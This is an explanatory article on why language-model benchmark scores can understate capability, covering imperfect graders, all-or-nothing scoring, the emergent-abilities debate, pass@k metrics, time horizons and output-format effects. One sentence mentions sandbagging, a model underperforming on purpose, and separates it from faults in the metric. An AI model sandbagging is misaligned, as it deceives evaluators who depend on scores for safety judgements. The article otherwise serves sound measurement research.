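# How AI benchmarks can understate what a model can do, and how to check them

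## How a benchmark score is produced, and how it can fall below capability

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a rule that turns a model's answers into a number. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and government institutes run their own benchmarks. *BetterBench* (2024), a study of benchmark quality, uses a definition that also requires a community of researchers to have adopted the dataset and metric as a shared way to compare methods.

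Some benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions. Others give the model a job to do as an agent, which means it works in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and reacting to the results. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for agents, the agent has to fix real bugs reported in popular Python projects. It passes a task if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

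The resulting percentage depends on the instructions, the tools, the amount of text the model may produce and the program that marks the answers, as well as on the model, though people tend to quote it as a property of the model. Any of these conditions can lower the score of a model that could have done the work. A model's capability is what it can do with stated tools, budget and prompting. The score is evidence of that capability, but sometimes poor evidence, which matters most when someone treats a low score as reassurance about safety.

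### One task, from prompt to percentage

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research by running the code behind them. Suppose that one of its tasks asks for a figure that a script prints, and that the answer key holds 96.124991…

The task is a set of instructions plus a criterion for success. *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It calls a single question or problem a "test item" and the ability that the items are supposed to measure a "measurement construct". Here the construct is something like skill at computational reproduction.

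The model receives its instructions as a prompt. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) draws on three years of running such tests and warns that even minor variations in prompts or formatting can change results significantly. It adds that the prompts printed in papers often differ from the ones in the code.

A harness, the software around the model, delivers the prompt, supplies tools and memory, and records the run. Many researchers use "scaffold" for the part that lets the model act as an agent. The benchmark, the scaffold and the company serving the model may each add instructions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can therefore take some work to reconstruct what the agent saw. The harness also enforces a budget, which caps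 the tokens (the word pieces in which models read and write), steps, time or money the agent can use. The agent stops when it reaches the cap, even if it hasn't finished the task.

Suppose this agent finishes in time, runs the script correctly and submits 96.12. The submission goes to a grader, which may be a string match, a test suite, another model or a person. If the grader accepts only values very close to 96.124991…, the agent gets a zero. A metric then combines the marks from all tasks. With one attempt per task, the metric is usually the average. With several attempts, it may be pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%, so the same agent can look excellent or unreliable depending on the metric.

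The rejected 96.12 is a real case. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader matched numbers too rigidly, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that could not be reproduced exactly. After fixes, and with a less constrained scaffold, the model scored 95%. Kirgis and colleagues put the underestimation from overly strict numerical intervals at 17%, so most of the rise came from the other changes, presumably mainly the scaffold.

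Graders are crude because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best available tools for telling whether two texts mean the same thing are the very models under test. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Expert human markers would mostly solve it, but they are slow and expensive. Benchmark designers therefore restrict answers to a few options, match strings, run code against tests, or use a second model as judge and accept its errors.

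### Capability and performance

Psychologists faced the same problem long before anyone tested language models. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, what the system does when prompted to show that knowledge. A native English speaker who can't follow a sentence with four nested clauses has run out of working memory but still knows English grammar, whereas a monolingual English speaker who can't understand Mandarin doesn't know the language.

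Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor motor control. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, which they only had to watch, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along.

This reasoning need not excuse every failure, as Firestone's other example shows. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, but they also lack the vocal tract for it. So researchers brought up a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he still failed when he didn't need to speak, it was much safer to conclude that he lacked the competence. A claim that a benchmark hides a model's ability should be tested the same way, by removing the suspected obstacle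 and checking whether the score changes.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, ran this kind of test on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They define task demands as challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it targets. For example, putting sums in a story adds a reading demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Hu and Frank measured each ability in two ways. For word prediction, they measured the probability a model gave to the last word of a passage, first directly and then after a prompt asking which word was most likely to come next. For analogies between number patterns, they compared having the model choose the answer from a list with having it write the answer out.

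The version with fewer demands generally gave the higher score, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. The link between gap and size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities tested, but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the Pythia family of models, the gap stayed fairly flat across sizes in most of the tests. When a single model was tested at ten checkpoints during training, its ability showed up earlier on the less demanding tests. Choosing from a list also rewards lucky guesses, so some of the advantage there may not reflect ability, but guessing cannot explain the word-prediction result, where both versions measured the probability of the same word. All 13 models were base models, which have had no training in following instructions. A direct question probably adds much less difficulty for a current assistant, so the size of the effect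 is less likely to carry over than the mechanism.

For language models, capability under stated conditions is more practical to ask about than competence in Chomsky's idealised sense, because the conditions determine which obstacles count as faults. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token limit that stops an agent in the middle of a cyberattack exercise. The limit makes the score wrong if the benchmark is meant to measure general skill at cyberattacks, but not if it is meant to measure one particular combination of model, scaffold and budget. In that case, the open question is how far the score applies elsewhere. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, budget or further training. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without it evaluators risk missing abilities that do not appear under default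 settings. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but that is the model's behaviour rather than a fault in the metric.

### Random noise and systematic error

A benchmark score can be wrong because of random error or systematic error, and more testing reduces only random error. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably.

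Models sample their words with some randomness, so two runs of the same test rarely give exactly the same score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation with 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run one picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from sampling. A published improvement of two or three points may therefore be only noise.

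The choice of questions is a separate source of randomness, since any benchmark holds only a sample of the questions it might have held. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this data noise from the prediction noise of repeated answers. For pass-or-fail marks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n independent questions as

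√( s(1 − s) / n )

At a score of 80%, the standard error is 3.1 points on a benchmark of 164 questions, the size of the coding test HumanEval, and 0.6 points on one of 5,000 questions. Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error.

Running the same questions again reduces only the prediction noise. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, answering each question twice removes a third of the variance and answering four times removes half. Repeats can never remove more than two thirds. Reducing the remaining variance requires new questions, unless the evaluator only wants to know how the model does on this fixed list. NIST, the US standards institute, calls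 performance on the fixed list benchmark accuracy in its *New Report* of February 2026, and calls performance on all similar questions generalized accuracy.

None of this helps with a grader that rejects 96.12. The grader will reject it on every run, so more runs would only narrow the error bars around the wrong number. New questions of the same kind would be graded the same way. Faults in the test environment can have a similar effect. Anthropic notes that trials which fail for a shared reason, such as too little memory on the test machine, are not independent, although on a results sheet they look like repeated evidence that the model cannot do the task. In the company's experience, when a frontier model scores zero on a task across many attempts, the task is usually broken.

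### The arithmetic of an imperfect grader

How much a grader's mistakes distort a score depends on how good the model is. Let c be the share of tasks that the model truly solves in the test. Let b be the false negative rate, the chance that the grader marks a correct answer wrong, and a the false positive rate, the chance that it marks a wrong answer correct. Correct answers make up a share c of the total, and a fraction 1 − b of them pass. Wrong answers make up 1 − c, and a fraction a of them pass. The score to expect is therefore

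S = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a

or, after collecting the terms in c,

S = a + (1 − a − b)c

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same straight line for graders that are themselves language models. It is an old result from the study of imperfect diagnostic tests, and if a and b are known one can run it backwards to correct a score. With both error rates at 10%, it gives these values:

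| Truly solved (c) | Score (S) | Error in the score | Share of recorded failures that were correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | +10 points | 0% |
| 30% | 34% | +4 points | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | none | 10% |
| 90% | 82% | −8 points | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | −10 points | 100% |

The same grader gives the weak model 4 points too many and the strong one 8 too few. A weak model produces many wrong answers that the grader might pass and few correct ones that it might fail, while a strong model does the reverse. The errors cancel when c equals a/(a + b), which is 50% here. Lee and colleagues give the example of a more lenient grader, with a at 30% and b at 10%, whose errors cancel at 75%. If a strict grader almost never passes a wrong answer, a is close to zero and S is about c(1 − b), which is too low for every model that solves anything.

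Even a perfect model's expected score is at most 1 − b. As models improve, their scores cluster near that limit, so progress appears to stall even though the models are still improving. The last column of the table shows the effect on recorded failures. Nearly every recorded failure is real for the model at 30%, but half are correct answers that the grader rejected for the model at 90%. This is the reverse of the pattern in Hu and Frank, where the obstacles lowered the scores of less capable models most.

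Measured differences between models also shrink, by the factor 1 − a − b. The two models with true scores of 30% and 90% are 60 points apart, but their benchmark scores differ by 48 points. Random noise does not shrink with the gap, so detecting a given real improvement takes roughly 1.6 times as many questions as with a perfect grader.

The formula accounts only for the grader's effect on the score. A bad prompt, a missing tool or a tight budget lowers c, and even a flawless grader would record the lower value.

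Comparing models this way also assumes that a and b are the same for each model, and they may not be. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to grade answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. On the mathematics questions, the factor 1 − a − b was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. On biology, it was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, so low that the grade hardly depended on whether Gemma's answer was right. In one comparison, Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same pair of error rates, and the estimate confidently favoured the wrong model.

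## All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

Even a grader that never makes a mistake can hide progress if it gives 1 for a fully correct result and 0 for anything else. Suppose a task takes L steps and the model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is p multiplied by itself L times:

S = p^L

A scheme that gives partial credit for each correct step would award p on average. For a task of 20 steps, the two schemes compare as follows:

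| Chance of getting a step right (p), also the average partial credit | Expected mistakes per task | All-or-nothing score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising step accuracy from 50% to 80% is the biggest improvement in the table, but it adds only about one point to the all-or-nothing score, while going from 95% to 99% adds 46 points. The slope of the curve is Lp^(L−1), which is close to zero for most of the range and approaches L as p approaches 1. So if step accuracy rises steadily across a series of models, their scores stay near zero and then climb steeply, and the ability seems to appear suddenly.

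Real tasks rarely meet these assumptions. An agent that rereads its work may catch mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 5% of steps but fixes four in five of them, its effective step accuracy is 99%, and it finishes 82% of the tasks instead of 36%. Tasks also differ in difficulty. A model that makes no mistakes on half the tasks and gets 80% of the steps right on the other half has an average step accuracy of 90%, but it completes 51% of the tasks instead of the 12% in the table. Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, which lowers the score. The formula therefore predicts the shape of the curve better than the exact score.

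### The dispute over emergent abilities

All-or-nothing scoring is central to a long argument about how language models improve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

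Wei and colleagues anticipated the scoring objection, noting that exact string matching may disguise gradual gains on long answers. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 benchmarks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the correct answer rose while their scores stayed near chance. But they called the metric "at best an incomplete explanation" for jumps in scores, since several occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to complete.

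Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the objection into testable predictions in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They assumed that a model's error in predicting a token falls smoothly as the model grows, so the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly too. Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is then roughly p^L. Token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, is roughly L(1 − p), which is linear in p. Scoring the same outputs by edit distance should therefore make the jump disappear.

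The researchers tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by edit distance. The researchers then measured accuracy again with many more test questions. All of the models now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. The small models had been getting some problems right, but too few for the original test to detect. This is stronger evidence than the change of metric because the scoring stayed strict.

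In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer et al. also examined where performance jumps suddenly with model size in BIG-Bench. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any jumps, and over 92% of the jumps that an earlier list had marked by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. The 92% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since widely used metrics will tend to show more jumps. For LaMDA, whose outputs were available, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the right value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others).

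Finally, they created jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild images got steadily better as their size increased, but when the researchers counted a rebuilt image as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers required several correct answers in a row. These experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump, but not that metrics caused the jumps reported in language models. The researchers say that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have real ones.

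The most direct reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted scores against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same text and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K, scores rose above chance only after loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and C-Eval, they also checked two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option, and found the same threshold. The mathematics problems have multi-step solutions and an exact-match grader, so p^L could still explain the threshold there.

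The Brier score, however, had already begun to improve before the threshold. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task, and a simple calculation supports this. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an expected Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75, although neither has any information about the answer. Some of the smooth improvement in Brier score may therefore come from models becoming less confident in their guesses, so the LaMDA result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge.

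Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later worked with a larger team to examine why multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), they measured how closely the score on each question correlated with training compute, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to 40% when the researchers rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed options. Converting the result to accuracy lowered the share further, and using the Brier score instead did not restore it.

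A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose more training raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20%, but raises that of a wrong option from 5% to 30%. The model is now more likely to produce the correct answer, but its score on the question drops from 1 to 0. A continuous metric computed from the same options has the same problem, so the 2023 advice to prefer continuous metrics for forecasting is not enough for multiple-choice tests.

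More recent work suggests that some jumps in individual models are real, but that the change is gradual across a population of models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They used hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew gradually. Researchers usually train one model per size, so they would see a jump wherever their model happened to land in the successful group. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous loss metric. They also found a real threshold, but at a much smaller size than the one where most networks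 succeeded.

The team found the same split on MMLU with 80 partly reset copies of a small Qwen model. After training on a mix with 10% exam questions, one group scored near 0% and the other at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The copies near 0% had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so this jump reflects the ability to answer in the required form more than knowledge of the subjects. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, which a pass-or-fail cutoff could not have produced.

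According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), averaging easy and hard questions together can also produce a misleading jump in scores. It recommends checking whether a claimed jump remains after changing the metric, question subset and prompt. A zero on a long exact-match task is weak evidence that a model lacks the component skills, because a single error in a long answer can cause it. That explanation doesn't apply to a chance-level score on a multiple-choice test, so dismissing such a score requires a different one.

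### Small gains and long tasks

The formula also works in reverse. For a chosen success rate s, the longest task a model can complete has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With s at 50%, a step accuracy of 99% gives about 69 steps and 99.9% gives about 693. A benchmark made of single steps would record a gain of 0.9 points while the feasible length grew tenfold. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Partial credit therefore hides progress as well, but near the top of the scale, where all-or-nothing scoring is more sensitive.

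Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed common five-letter words with a number for each. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer directly.

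Step accuracy fell as the task went on, so p was not constant. Part of the decline came from having more text to handle. To look for another cause, the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, and models then made more mistakes of their own. This effect persisted in larger models but not in models that reasoned before answering. Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long, simple tasks are often errors in execution rather than in reasoning, which matters for the Tower of Hanoi tests discussed later.

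### What a score of zero rules out

Strict scoring produces a lot of zeros, and a zero leaves more room for ability than people tend to assume. If a model's true success rate is q, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the upper end of a 95% bound:

q ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 failures in a row, the true success rate may still be 3%. The model in the first table that gets 80% of its steps right would score 0 out of 100 almost one time in three. A 3% success rate matters if someone can keep trying, because 100 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

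*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes PassUntil, a way to measure very small success rates. The evaluator keeps sampling answers until r of them pass, then divides r by the number of samples. With up to 100,000 samples per question, Hu and colleagues could measure success rates of around 1 in 100,000. They found that small models that would normally have scored zero improved steadily with size. From a series of smaller models, they predicted the code-generation score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, with an error of 0.05%.

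Hu and colleagues prefer dense sampling to switching metrics because it keeps the strict metric and improves its resolution. They object that evaluators care about exact answers, and that a smooth curve on edit distance or a similar measure doesn't explain why exact answers suddenly become common. Dense sampling did not make every task predictable. On some tasks, performance improved smoothly but accelerated more than the usual scaling formula allows, and the researchers rejected multi-step reasoning as the explanation.

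The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone gives 25%. Even with free-form answers, a model can get lucky in 100,000 attempts, so the team removed film titles that were common words from a test where models name a film from emojis. When r is 1, the estimate is also too high on average, at 4.7% for a task with a true rate of 1%. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) with r of at least 2 removes this bias. For agents, the main obstacle is the length of each run. Sampling a short answer 100,000 times from a small model is feasible, but running an agent for hours that many times isn't.

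### One success in k attempts, or k out of k

When an evaluator does run several attempts, there is a choice about how to combine them. For a task with success rate q and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

pass^k = q^k

An evaluator has to calculate these for each task and then average them, because an overall success rate can hide very different patterns. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

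METR runs each task six times. Suppose GPT-5's success rate is 50% on every task in the mixed group, so that its overall average is also 50%. Its pass@6 is then

1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5^6) ≈ 66%

and its pass^6 is

1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5^6 ≈ 34%

Putting the 50% average straight into the formulas would give 98% and 2%, which overstates the agent's chance of success with retries and greatly understates its consistency.

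In practice, the true rates are unknown, and estimating them from small samples requires a correction. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the standard estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), and the standard estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three successes in six attempts, this gives a pass@2 of 80% and a pass^2 of 20%.

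Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that users expect to be consistent. Pass@k describes usefulness fairly only if someone can tell which attempt worked, as a programmer with a good test suite can. A customer who receives six conflicting answers about a refund can't tell which one is right.

### Success thresholds in time horizons

METR's time horizon also depends on how much reliability one asks for. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled human. It then fits a curve to an agent's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. One can write the curve as

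P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. To get the 80% horizon, METR reads the same curve at 80%. The runs, the grader and the token budget are all unchanged.

According to figures from METR's report quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. For OpenAI's earlier model o3, the figures were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 49% longer than o3's at the 50% threshold and 25% longer at the 80% threshold. Both improvements are small next to the uncertainty, which METR (2026) says has historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

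If failures came only from a constant chance of error per minute of work, the formula from Sinha and colleagues would put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 44 minutes. The actual horizon is shorter, probably because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, as the split into thirds suggests. Extending the fitted curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

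The gap between thresholds can be larger for newer models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its 80% horizon was only about an hour. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite behind these figures. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

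The same multiple of human time can correspond to different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small change in success rate could therefore move an 80% horizon in that flat range a long way.

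The choice of tasks can matter more than the threshold. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. GPT-5's time horizons at the two thresholds differ by a factor of only 5.5.

### When only a finished job has value

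There is still a good case for strict scoring. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a bug fix that breaks another feature may be worse than no fix. An agent that earns 95% partial credit on 20-step tasks may deliver a usable result only about a third of the time, and anyone deciding whether to give it the work needs that lower number. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves say the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies on whether human judgement has similar thresholds.

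Partial credit can also exaggerate how close a model is to success. An agent that completes 19 routine steps on every task but always fails the one hard step earns 95%, and p^L would predict a success rate of 36%, but the agent never finishes a task. Similarly, a model that adds four-digit numbers column by column without ever carrying gets the last digit right every time and the others about half the time, so it earns well over half of the credit without knowing how to add. Reading a few of its wrong answers would reveal the problem faster than either kind of score.

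Partial credit is more useful than all-or-nothing scoring for forecasting, because a model can keep scoring zero on whole tasks while its accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 80%. It also matters in tests of dangerous abilities. A model that completes 19 of the 20 steps in a cyberattack exercise still scores zero without partial credit, but a person with some expertise might be able to supply the missing step.

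## Required answer formats and graders that miss correct answers

A model can solve a problem and still get no credit if its answer isn't in a form the benchmark accepts or the grader fails to recognise it. In the formula for an imperfect grader, a required format that makes the model reason worse lowers c, the share of tasks it truly solves, while a grader that misses correct answers raises b, the false negative rate. Both problems lower the score, so the score alone can't distinguish them, and researchers have sometimes confused the two.

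### How a benchmark imposes a format

The mildest way to get a required format is to ask the model in the prompt to finish with "Answer:" and a letter, or to reply in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data as labelled fields. The evaluator can add a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. Several companies that serve models also offer a JSON mode, which is meant to produce valid JSON but doesn't enforce a particular schema.

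Constrained decoding is stricter. A model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability p. The decoder, the software that picks the token, rules out every token that would break the format and rescales the rest:

q(token) = p(token) / (total p of the allowed tokens)

Suppose a schema has a single numerical field, and without the schema the model would begin its answer with "Let" 90% of the time, "12" 6% of the time and "7" 4% of the time. The decoder removes "Let", so "12" rises to 60% and "7" to 40%. The output is guaranteed to fit the schema, but the model has to give a number before it does any working.

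A schema that starts with a field for reasoning avoids this. The maths example in OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* lists the steps first and the final answer last. The guide recommends enforced schemas over JSON mode, and OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) says that outputs in strict mode will match the schema. An answer can still be wrong when the output is valid JSON and matches the schema.

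### The 2024 dispute over JSON

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with three ways of getting structured output: format instructions, JSON mode, and a two-step method in which the model answers in ordinary language and then converts its answer to the required format. The study tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. On reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics and joining the last letters of several names, stricter formats generally lowered scores, while the two-step method nearly matched free text. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

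GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on the last-letter task in JSON mode because every response gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% when the prompt only asked for JSON and 23% when it specified a schema. But Tam and colleagues' table of parsing errors lists 60% of that model's JSON answers on GSM8K as unreadable, which may account for much of the drop.

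Will Kurt of .txt, a company that sells structured generation, published a rebuttal titled *Say What You Mean*. He objected that the structured and unstructured runs had used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt instructed Llama 3 8B to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema. Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the required structure and reran three tasks on the same model. Accuracy was 78% with enforced structure and 77% without it on GSM8K, 77% and 73% on last letters, and 44% and 41% on shuffled objects.

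Kurt concludes that structure improves performance, but the last-letter test has only 150 questions. Each score therefore has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a gain of four points could easily be noise. The rerun better supports the conclusion that the large loss came from the prompt. A test of Google's Gemini also suggests that the prompt matters. Castillo's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* found structured output comparable to free text overall, but the score on shuffled objects was 86%, against 97% in free text, when only the model's configuration contained the schema.

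### Which models lose accuracy

Later experiments controlled the prompts better and still found losses, mostly in smaller models. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple synthetic tasks in arithmetic, logic and object tracking. Enforcing a schema, rather than just asking for JSON in the prompt, raised valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2, did better with enforcement because it had handled JSON so badly without it.

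Ray's calendar test isolates the effect more clearly. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a tool call, and all of its outputs were valid whether or not the decoder enforced the schema. The share that were correct fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one case the model booked 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would have accepted.

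Asking somewhat larger models for a format lowers their accuracy more than enforcing it does. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% without restoring accuracy, so failure to follow the format does not explain the loss. A better decoder could recover little of the loss, since most of it occurred before the decoder intervened.

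Lee and colleagues also tested four closed models. Format instructions lowered GPT-5 nano's score by about 5 points on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1 to 3 points higher with them. In one case, however, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 points when the decoder forced it to answer in XML, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". The older GPT-5 nano handled the same format well.

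Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the loss depends on how much capacity a model has left after dealing with the problem. Fan gave four models 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition questions. Fan tested free reasoning, a long JSON schema, and a control that asked for the same analysis as the schema but in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of a longer prompt.

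| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

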